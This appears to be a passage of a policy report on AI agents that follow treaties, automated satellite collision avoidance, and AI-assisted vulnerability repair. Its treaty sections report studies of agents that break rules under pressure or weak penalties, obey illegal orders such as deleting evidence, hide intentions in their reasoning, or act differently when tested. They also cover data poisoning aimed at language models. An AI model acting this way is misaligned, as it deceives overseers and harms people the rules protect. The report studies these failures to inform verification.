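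The other old problem is that states exploit loopholes, and AI agents could make it worse. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their state and indifferent to the law. A human official ordered to cut off a hospital might refuse, leak the order to a newspaper or worry about being prosecuted later. A henchman agent has none of these reasons to hold back. It might even breach a treaty without an order because doing so would help its state. Other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even an honest state would struggle to make a believable promise.

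An agent might also reason that it is free to act because the treaty binds only states and it is not a state. The simplest remedy is a clause specifying which agents the treaty covers. Settling whether an agent's act counts as its state's act would also help.

Since an agent can consult a very long text, states could also write much more detailed treaties, with separate rules for particular military bases, data centres or submarine cables. An annex to the hospital agreement could list every network that a hospital uses. This would leave less to interpretation, but the list would also help an attacker. Longer treaties are also harder to negotiate and contain more text that the parties could contradict.

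### How an agent would read the clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. These rules also apply as customary law to states that have not joined the convention, including the United States. Article 31 requires a good-faith reading that gives the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

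In the hospital case, the ordinary meaning of "disrupt" probably covers an outage that stops laboratory results, whether or not anyone intended it. The context includes the rest of the treaty and related agreements. If another article bans attacks "aimed at" water plants, the drafters knew how to require an aim and left it out for hospitals, which supports the broad reading. A preamble about protecting patients would also support that reading. The agent must also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them. If the meaning is still ambiguous or the result is absurd, Article 32 allows the agent to consult the records of the negotiations.

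An agent under pressure might read an emergency exception into the treaty, but the urgency of the attack on A's grid would not be enough to justify one. Miles argues in *Implied Terms in Treaties* that interpreters can find unwritten terms only in exceptional cases, and only by interpreting the treaty's words.

The convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that an agent may interpret one to guide its own conduct, although its reading would not bind anyone else. The practical obstacles are larger. Negotiating records are often scattered, and those of the Council of Europe are almost entirely closed. Someone could also plant false evidence of how states apply a treaty. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts, has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In tests, leading chatbots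 repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Requiring agents to use an authenticated archive instead of the open web would reduce this danger.

States can also agree on special meanings and appoint their own interpreter. The hospital agreement might define a disruption as any loss of service longer than one minute, and set up a tribunal of human judges to settle what the definition leaves open. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has such a tribunal. The judges could rule on both real and hypothetical incidents, giving agents a body of cases to follow. The hypothetical cases would be especially useful in cyber defence, because no tribunal could hear the parties while an attack was under way. If the judges had already considered a case involving a shared network, the agent could find their answer within seconds.

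A tribunal's rulings can diverge from what the member states wanted, and those states may then leave the treaty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body took on a large role in interpreting trade law and later became the subject of a political fight.

### How well models interpret rules

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the most carefully designed test of AI legal judgement, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

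GPT-4o followed precedent and was not noticeably affected by sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, it upheld the conviction in every run, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. Law students behaved much like the model. GPT-4o is now old, but tests on many other models largely confirmed the result.

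States might prefer a predictable, rather literal reader to one swayed by sympathy. But the 100 runs measure how stable one model's answers were, and are not 100 independent opinions. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the originals were too long for it.

AI models have had mixed results on international law. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI-written briefs, entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, received average to superior scores, with better marks for organisation than for legal analysis. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic human rights scenarios that lawyers had annotated. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and scores on single tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. The Vienna rules on treaty interpretation start from the ordinary meaning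 of words, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found in controlled experiments that models' judgements about ordinary meaning were not robust.

A model may also give a sound answer without using the method it describes. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law. The models correctly explained that identifying a customary rule requires evidence of what states do and what they believe the law to be. But further questioning showed that the models had reached their answers through a general literature search, which included reports by non-profit groups. States could decide to evaluate agents by their answers rather than their method, as they largely do with human judges, whose reasoning nobody can observe directly either. They would then need to test the agents on a great many cases.

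### How well models obey them

Models usually refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with breaches of humanitarian law, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

The hospital order is a harder case because nobody asks the agent to harm a hospital. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, on matters such as data protection and copyright. It used 60 original requests, expanded to 600 by rewriting. The best model acted lawfully 55.3% of the time and the worst 38.1%. Giving the best model the relevant legal text and telling it to comply made a negligible difference. The exact percentages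 are uncertain because the rewritten requests were of lower quality and, in one category, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models in the role of a company's purchasing agent. The models were told about an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the required certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. The study varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, and added pressure from managers and employees. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. The table gives the compliance rates for six of the models, in percent, without the added pressure.

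| Model | Rule worded as a command, no fine mentioned | Same command, with a small and unlikely fine | Rule stated as a fact, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

When a weak penalty was mentioned, some models treated breaking the rule as acceptable if they took the penalty. This is a problem for treaties because their enforcement is often weak, and any agent that has read about international law will know that. Several models also complied much less when the rule was not worded as a command, and diplomats like soft wording, such as promises to "endeavour" to do something. A treaty meant to guide AI agents would need plain prohibitions, which are often the hardest terms to get states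 to sign.

Agents may also break a treaty if their superiors order them to. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times by having a simulated chief executive tell an agent to do something illegal. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, Grok-4 refused half the time, and Amazon's Nova 2 never refused. An officer whose power grid is failing would probably press an agent at least as hard to break a treaty.

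None of these experiments tested an agent trained to follow a particular treaty, or the strongest models of late 2026, so they do not show that the proposal would fail. They do suggest that a state could not rely on pasting the treaty into an ordinary model's instructions. Better models alone may not solve the problem. Okamoto and colleagues found that benchmark scores did not predict compliance, and *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that agents that did well at their tasks under pressure often followed the rules less.

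*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can "reflect" on legal issues and decide to refuse. One alternative is to leave that judgement with people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a defence system in which a separate "legal interlock" blocks any engagement outside the mission plan, while the commander and a legal officer judge whether an attack is lawful. In the hospital case, they would have to consider the shared network before approving the plan. This is slower, but a list of permitted targets is much easier to check than a model's legal reasoning.

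### Checking another state's agents

State B would want proof that A's agents follow the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as processes or tools that increase one party's confidence that the other is following the rules, and identifies well-resourced states as the main threat. A company might cheat to save money, but a state can use its intelligence service to help it cheat.

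Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several ways to check a state's AI agents. Inspectors could confirm that the model running in a data centre is identical to an approved version. They could also measure its energy use to detect heavy computation that does not appear in its written reasoning. Agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare samples of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. As a precedent, companies already let foreign governments examine their source code in secure facilities.

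Most of these methods require some of the intrusion that the proposal was meant to avoid. B needs access to the computers that run A's cyber defence, though it no longer needs to read A's orders. That access may be easier to grant, since inspectors can compare two copies of a model without learning what the agent has been doing, but it is still a lot to ask of a military.

The model's written reasoning would help with checking. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking. But when developers train a model by penalising bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model can learn to hide them. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Every new version would need checking again, and AI companies release one every few months.

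Even a perfectly obedient agent depends on what its state tells it. The officer in A could give it a false map showing the hospital on a different network. Or the officer could divide the job among several agents, each taking a step that looks lawful by itself. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that in the second case, each agent may conclude that any illegality is due to the others. Approving the model would prevent neither trick, so inspectors would also have to check the agents' inputs and how the agents work together.

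A could also run a second, unrestricted agent in secret. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a single cyber operation may not need one. If the hospital then lost its network, B would struggle to prove who was responsible. Other promises are easier to check. If A had agreed to send B a regular share of some resource, B would soon notice if it didn't arrive.

### When two agents read a clause differently

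Suppose states A and B are both honest, and their treaty forbids them to "disrupt" hospitals. A's agent concludes that a ten-minute outage is too short to count, while B's agent concludes that any outage is a breach. A causes a ten-minute outage in good faith, and B retaliates for what it sees as a violation.

A government's lawyer, unlike a neutral judge, looks for a defensible reading of a text that suits the government rather than the best reading. Maas and Olasunkanmi think that states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests altogether, and that parties might tolerate small differences in interpretation for the sake of cooperation. That may work for a trade rule, but it is riskier in cyber defence, where the other side may respond before anyone has compared the two readings. Differences could also arise innocently, from versions of the treaty in two languages or from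 national courts' different approaches to interpretation.

Besides a tribunal, the treaty could direct agents to follow one another's practice. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, which would help their readings of the treaty converge, but they could converge on a bad one. If A's agents treat ten minutes as harmless and B's agents copy them, the clause gets weaker without any government deciding to weaken it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to help shape the rules that govern them. Periodic review by the tribunal would at least give people a chance to object.

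### Private agents

Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on agents that states deploy and mostly set aside private ones. This leaves a large gap, because a state could hire a contractor whose agents the treaty does not cover.

They briefly suggest some ways to close it. The treaty could oblige each state to pass a law requiring private agents on its territory to follow the same rules, or make the state responsible for every violation by an agent operating from there. States could also deploy treaty-following agents to police the private ones, and AI companies could agree on a shared code among themselves. Making the state responsible would give it a strong reason to supervise its contractors, but governments may be reluctant to answer for software they have never seen. A law would constrain companies that can be fined or closed down, but the criminals who attacked A's grid from rented servers in B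 would ignore it.

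## How do satellite operators share decisions with automated systems?

Satellite operators agree on rules beforehand, let software act on them, and review the record afterwards. This is a limited version of what treaty-following agents would do, and it makes orbital traffic the closest working example of delegated authority between organisations. Most of the software follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as moving a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds a set threshold. Learned AI, which finds patterns in past data, has a small role so far, mainly in forecasting.

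### From warning to manoeuvre

Suppose that two companies' satellites have a 1 in 5,000 chance of colliding in two days. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, describe how American operators usually handle such a conjunction:

1. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron tracks satellites and debris. Each operator also sends the squadron a file predicting its satellite's path, including planned manoeuvres.
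2. Every eight hours the squadron compares the predicted paths, typically for the week ahead. It draws an imaginary volume around each object to allow for uncertainty, and warns the operators if two volumes meet.
3. The operators work out the probability of a collision. Most act above 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 5,000 calls for a manoeuvre unless the data on the other object are too poor to trust.
4. The operators settle who moves. If the other object is debris, the choice is obvious.
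5. The operator that is moving plans a new path and sends it to the squadron for screening, because a dodge can steer a satellite towards a third object.
6. The satellite changes course.

Estimates of the probability in the third step can differ widely. *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023) reports that in April 2021, EU observers put the chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a spent rocket body at one in five, while other analysts put it at one in fifty. The objects missed each other. Two operators using the same threshold can therefore disagree about whether a conjunction has crossed it.

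The fourth step depends on calls and emails between people, and it can fail for mundane reasons. In 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites after the company did not respond to updated warnings. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX blamed a glitch in its paging system.

### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or roughly 800 a day, according to de Selding in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. In a July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gave a figure of 207,152 for the same six months a year later, or about 1,140 a day. According to the report, a Starlink satellite now moves when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, which is more than 300 times stricter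 than the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. De Selding noted that SpaceX had already lowered its threshold by the time of the 2025 count, so the long-term rise in manoeuvres does not simply measure how crowded orbit has become.

People could just about approve every manoeuvre themselves. At ten minutes each, 1,140 manoeuvres a day would take 190 hours, which is enough work for 24 engineers on eight-hour shifts. But by the end of a shift, tired engineers might approve manoeuvres without checking them properly.

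Starlink's operators could not approve each step behind the manoeuvres because there are too many. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software works. About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculates its position and checks its path for the next 48 hours against the squadron's warnings. If the risk is too high, the software tries other paths until one passes. A separate planning program handles routine adjustments, but only the collision-avoidance program can change anything due within the next 12 hours. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, which together make over 1.4 million checks a day.

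All of this automation follows fixed rules. People chose the threshold, the 12-hour lock and the order in which the programs act. An engineer can replay a manoeuvre to see which rule produced it.

Speed is the other argument for leaving people out. SpaceX's *Stargaze* (2026) describes a close approach in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator was manoeuvring it without sharing its path. The two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart, but five hours beforehand the other satellite moved, reducing the expected distance to about 60 metres. Within an hour of SpaceX detecting this, the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX says that requiring human approval might have prevented this response. That is possible, but a duty engineer can read an alert in much less than five hours. The eight-hour screening cycle would have been the bigger obstacle, since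 the warning could have arrived after the satellites had passed.

Keeping the risk of each manoeuvre low does not limit the combined risk of all manoeuvres. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, as saying that a manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million. If the remaining risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a total of one million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. The 63% is probably too high, because SpaceX moves satellites even when the risk is already below one in a million. Still, the total risk grows with the size of the fleet, and SpaceX has applied to expand to 100,000 satellites. Doubling the number of satellites in one band of orbits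 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

A strict threshold also has drawbacks. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", burning fuel to avoid collisions that were never going to happen. Each maneuver also changes a path that other operators were relying on.

Operators mostly settle which decisions to leave to automated systems before any particular conjunction arises. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres between their fleets. NASA announces its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to them. SpaceX has a different arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way elsewhere. The passing satellite has the first chance to move, well ahead of time, and the Starlink satellite moves later if the danger remains.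 Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in the latest six months, by SpaceX's count, so SpaceX's software acts alone in most conjunctions.

### When both fleets steer themselves

The NASA agreement works because one side keeps to its announced path. If two automated fleets both changed course at short notice, they could dodge into each other, or one could make a routine adjustment just as the other dodged. Newman and Hejduk advise operators of automated satellites to allow 16 hours for screening, in case a file misses one eight-hour cycle. For fleets that plan manoeuvres only a few hours ahead, Hejduk and colleagues call the problem "simply not resolvable" under the old procedure.

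NASA's Starling, a swarm of four small satellites, was built to test automated flight. It shared a launch with other spacecraft that was due to place it in the middle of Starlink's orbits. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but conjunctions (close approaches) still occurred. NASA, SpaceX and their partners therefore designed a service that would compare both fleets' planned paths and return warnings in less than a minute.

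The designers first wanted a central service that would reject any path that created a serious risk, but they dropped the idea for practical reasons. Under a first-come, first-served rule, whichever operator next updated its path would have had to move, even if the update only reflected a change in space weather. Operators would then have had a reason to send updates less often, although a traffic service needs frequent updates. More sophisticated rules would have required companies to disclose private details about their fleets. They would also have required one authority that Europe, India, Russia and China all accepted, which Newman and Hejduk thought highly unlikely.

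They settled on something closer to a noticeboard. When the service finds a serious conjunction, it creates an entry with one of three labels:

- "None" means that neither operator has taken a position.
- "Claimed" means that one operator has accepted responsibility for moving and will soon submit a new path. The other should avoid changing course until the satellites have passed.
- "Refused" means that an operator will not move, perhaps because its satellite has no engine or because too little time remains.

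An operator that sees "none" or "refused" can claim the conjunction and complain later. The service enforces nothing, but it keeps a record that each country's licensing authority can audit. Hejduk and colleagues admit that this seems "underwhelming at first", but point out that a central authority could not have forced an operator to move either.

The noticeboard could let some operators freeload. If one operator has to commit 24 hours before a conjunction and another can wait until 12 hours before, the second can wait for the first to move. The designers leave this problem to licensing authorities, which would have to issue guidance on sharing the burden fairly.

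### What Starling tested

The plan for the Starling 1.5 experiment was cautious. Engineers would set the risk threshold artificially low so that harmless passes would trigger the procedure. People with kill switches would watch and handle any dangerous conjunction by hand. The plan originally allowed nine months from January 2024, but trouble with one satellite, which rebooted frequently, delayed the start to May.

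NASA announced the result in March 2025. Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service, then planned and carried out a maneuver without human help, resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite. SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* (2025) refers to "maneuvers", but NASA's accounts describe only one. A NASA page revised in March 2026 calls the event a "conjunction simulation test", so it was probably not a real emergency.

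The test showed that the whole sequence, from warning to manoeuvre, can work between two organisations' automated satellites without a phone call. NASA has not published a count of the test's successes and failures. One manoeuvre cannot show how the service would handle hundreds of conjunctions at once, or an operator that claims responsibility and then loses contact with its satellite. NASA also did not report a case in which both operators refused to move. Both operators were American, had spent years designing the system together, and wanted it to succeed. The published design relies on orbital calculations and thresholds, so the test also provides little evidence about sharing decisions with learned AI.

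The screening service continued after the experiment ended. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* describes it as permanently free for satellite operators, with results typically available in less than a minute. It now also uses data from Stargaze, a network of nearly 30,000 star trackers (small navigation cameras) aboard Starlink satellites, whose rollout SmallSat News reported in August 2026. The US government is building its own space traffic service. It began offering on-demand screening to test users in May 2025, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2* (2025).

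SpaceX therefore runs both the noticeboard and more than 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 working satellites in orbit. Few others could have built the service so quickly, and SpaceX's dual role doesn't make its data wrong. But an operator in a dispute with SpaceX might want a record kept by someone else.

### Negotiation and mediation in CREAM

ESA's Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM) project, which began in 2020, would give operators more help in reaching an agreement. One component, AutoCA, advises a single operator on whether and how to move a satellite. Another, AutoSTM, connects operators with one another. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes how AutoSTM applies rules to work out which operator is responsible, evaluates the proposed manoeuvres, and starts a negotiation or mediation if necessary. On Starling's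 noticeboard, by contrast, a satellite moves only if its operator volunteers.

A third component records messages between operators and gives both sides cryptographic proof that each message was sent and received, so neither can later deny it. In the Aeolus case, this would at least have helped establish who had received what. The component also recommends a mediator if operators haven't reached an agreement by the negotiation deadline, and it flags operators that overuse mediation. *Space Traffic Coordination Monitor* (Hanson, Uba and colleagues, 2025) defines overuse as requesting mediation in at least 90% of an operator's cases. An operator that requested it in 85% of cases would not be flagged, but Hanson and colleagues present these as simplified rules to prove the concept. They tested the component only with simulated operators.

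Mediation would be difficult because operators would have to agree before their satellites pass each other. The published descriptions don't say who the mediators would be, or what would happen if an operator rejected the outcome. A workable system would probably need a default rule for when time runs out, such as having the more maneuverable satellite move.

CREAM also uses some learned AI. AutoCA includes models trained on past conjunction warnings to predict how the warnings about a new conjunction will change as it gets closer. If the risk is likely to disappear, the operator can wait and save fuel. Combining learned predictions with fixed coordination rules is sensible, but a fixed threshold offers little protection if a model wrongly forecasts that the risk will stay below it.

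The project is also exploring how much a satellite could decide alone. Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues, in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy* (2025), set out four options. People and computers on the ground can do everything, as now. They can plan a manoeuvre and let the satellite decide at the last moment whether it is still needed. They can send up several manoeuvres for the satellite to combine. Or the satellite can assess the risk and design the manoeuvre itself. Oliveira and colleagues rule out having the satellite design a manoeuvre for the ground to approve, because waiting for approval would bring back most of the delay. In this design, people must oversee a fully automated satellite by setting limits before it manoeuvres.

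In August 2025, ESA's *CREAM* (2025) described the system as a ground-based prototype entering wider pilot use. The system could issue alerts and design manoeuvres for operators to carry out, and ESA was preparing demonstrations in orbit. In July 2026, Gugeanu still listed "shadow" operations, rehearsals run alongside operators' normal procedures, among the steps remaining before public use. CREAM has a more complete process for handling disagreement than Starling, but Starling has carried out a manoeuvre.

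### Two disputed near misses

In early April 2021, one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites passed one owned by OneWeb, a rival internet company. AIAA's *SpaceX, OneWeb Satellites Come Within 190 Feet of Each Other in Orbit* (2021) relays OneWeb's account that they came within 190 feet (58 metres) of each other. The Space Force had issued several "red alerts", and SpaceX switched off its "AI-powered" avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer its satellite out of the way.

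SpaceX rejected the story in a letter to the regulator. It said the satellites had passed more than 1,000 metres apart and would have missed each other even without a manoeuvre, according to Advanced Television's *SpaceX blasts OneWeb over "near miss" exaggeration* (2021). SpaceNews summarised SpaceX's chronology, in which the tracking company LeoLabs had put the risk well below 1 in 100,000, SpaceX's threshold at the time. A comparison of SpaceX's and OneWeb's own data had briefly shown a risk of 1.3%, more than a thousand times that threshold. SpaceX also said OneWeb had asked it to turn the system off and had since offered to retract its statements.

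The distance remains disputed, but in both accounts SpaceX kept its software from acting so that people at OneWeb could move their satellite. Operators need to be able to take authority back from an automated system, and here they did so by talking to each other. The label "AI-powered" was also misleading if the system was the one Hejduk and colleagues later described, which calculates paths and applies thresholds.

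The second dispute was between governments. In late 2021, China told the UN Secretary-General that its crewed space station, Tiangong, had manoeuvred in July and October to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that no Starlink satellite had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein suggests that China may have been more cautious, or that the two countries' instruments may have differed in accuracy or their analysts in method. All three could be true. An operator with a crew aboard has good reason to move at a level of risk that an operator of uncrewed satellites would ignore.

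A Chinese source questioned whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's sensitivity to close approaches. The public accounts don't establish that it was, but a government that sees an unexplained manoeuvre has to guess whether it was a test, a fault or a routine adjustment. China's complaint did not reach the UN until months after the first incident.

### The duty to consult

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty might seem to cover these cases. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals could cause potentially harmful interference with other states' activities in space, it must hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead.

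Ormsbee (2025), who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, argues in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* that the treaty's duty to consult has not kept up with automated manoeuvres. Ormsbee says the treaty's drafters assumed people would have time to talk, whereas automated systems now make "split-second decisions" to change a satellite's orbit. Such a manoeuvre may itself be harmful interference, yet the treaty's standard does not account for networks of automated systems that affect one another. Ormsbee cites the OneWeb and Tiangong incidents as evidence, and treats the first as a near collision without mentioning SpaceX's denial.

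The argument is right that diplomacy is too slow, but it overstates how little time there is. Starlink's software looks 48 hours ahead, and a satellite in its working orbit typically moves within about five hours of a plan being chosen. No foreign ministry could consult another 1,140 times a day on that schedule, but computers have ample time to exchange planned paths, as the Starling service does. Most dodges also make a collision less likely, so it is hard to see why each would count as harmful interference. A dodge that forced a crewed station to move would be a much stronger case.

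States could instead consult before any conjunction arises and agree on who moves, at what risk, how much notice to give, and whom to call when the software fails. Ormsbee's proposals go partly in this direction. They would allow instant consultation between automated systems, use launch and radio licences to make operators disclose how far they rely on automation, broaden "harmful interference" to include the knock-on effects of debris, and clarify who is liable after a crash. It is unsettled whether messages between two companies' computers can count as consultation between states, but states could agree in advance that they do, perhaps through the UN's space committee.

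Fixed rules suit this approach because one government can share a threshold and a rule about who moves, and another can check them against the record. Learned models are harder to consult about. A developer can share test results, but these may no longer hold after the model is retrained or in conditions missing from the training data, such as an unusually strong solar storm. Ormsbee writes that ESA already uses machine learning to predict collisions and adjust orbits automatically, but ESA itself describes CREAM as a prototype, with manoeuvres carried out from the ground. States still have time to agree on how to treat learned systems before many satellites depend on them.

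Getting the necessary information from every operator will be harder. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often in the latest six months were Chinese. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither planned paths nor contact details. SpaceX is not a neutral source, but it is easy to check whether an operator has provided a contact address, and automatic consultation cannot begin without one.

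## Which decisions in cyber defence can be left to AI?

Cyber defenders often have less time to act than satellite operators, so they have more reason to hand decisions to AI. The safest decisions to hand over, such as blocking suspicious traffic, affect only the defender's own machines and are easy to undo. Sending out a warning is riskier because nobody can take it back. Changing software on a computer abroad is riskier still, because the computer belongs to someone else and another country's law applies.

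A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend, such as hand over control of the computer. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Most countries have a national incident-response team that collects reports of attacks, warns domestic organisations and exchanges information with similar teams abroad. These teams mostly advise, and the owner of a computer decides whether to install a patch.

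### One flaw, from discovery to repair

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, as Scribner noted in *Black October* (2026). PHP is open source, so anyone can read and reuse its code. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors maintains it.

In 2024, one of these developers noticed that PHP could mishandle running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and that every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus, as many international meetings do, and could not agree on a repair. Work stalled and restarted for months.

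AI revealed how dangerous the flaw was. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that an attacker could exploit it to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and two weeks later the security firm Wiz reported more ways to exploit it.

The PHP team then had to confirm the reports. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that an OpenAI system called Daybreak Red traces a reported attack through the code, checks whether the damage would be as bad as claimed, and groups reports with the same cause. A person then tries to reproduce the problem, decides how severe it is, and writes or reviews the patch. AI is an adviser here, though a much more active one than a system that summarises documents.

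The maintainers also decide who hears about a flaw before the patch is public. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage procedure based on the PHP case, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a patch, while AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get private notice.
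3. Governments join.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The PHP flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. On October 20 their catalogue numbers began circulating online, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed details about them. According to the PHP Foundation, the software distributor Chainguard then released the patch early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.

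The internet company Cloudflare began blocking attack traffic at 03:02 UTC on October 21, as Krebs reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). PHP released its patches later that day, a day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the patches. Krebs reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but a threat analyst quoted in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) said that nobody had succeeded so far.

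The last step, installing the patch, was up to website operators around the world, and many may never do it. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might go unpatched. The patch was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from October.

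### What AI can repair by itself

People wrote or reviewed every PHP patch, so the case provides little evidence of what AI can do alone. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested this directly. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction during the contest. The final followed three unscored practice rounds, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

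For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. The competing AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and earned points for finding flaws, proving that they were real and patching them quickly and accurately. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

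The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and these are a better guide to ordinary work. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C ones. Six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. But the failures in C matter because PHP's core and most operating systems are written in it.

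The final cost $359,000 in computing and model fees, including $82,000 for language models. DARPA gives an average of $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as assessing a bug report. The teams patched 54 flaws, including both planted and real ones, so the total comes to about $6,600 per patched flaw. One team working alone might spend less per flaw, since the seven teams were often hunting the same ones. Neither figure includes the salaries of the engineers who built the systems.

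AI models have improved greatly since 2025, and their discoveries in 2026 are more impressive than those in the final. The Hacker News (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI's list of flaws found with AI included a 23-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, 34 in FreeBSD and ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. There is less evidence on repair, because in the best-documented cases people still check the findings and approve the patches. The competition also didn't test the hardest part of the PHP case, in which the maintainers had to choose among several candidate patches and so decide whose websites would break. Contestants only had to write a patch that worked.

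### Have human maintainers become the bottleneck?

AI has made vulnerability reports easy to write, but people still need a long time to check them. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability, so about one report in eight was worth publishing. If each closed report took one working day, the team spent 106 person-days on them in a period with about 75 working days.

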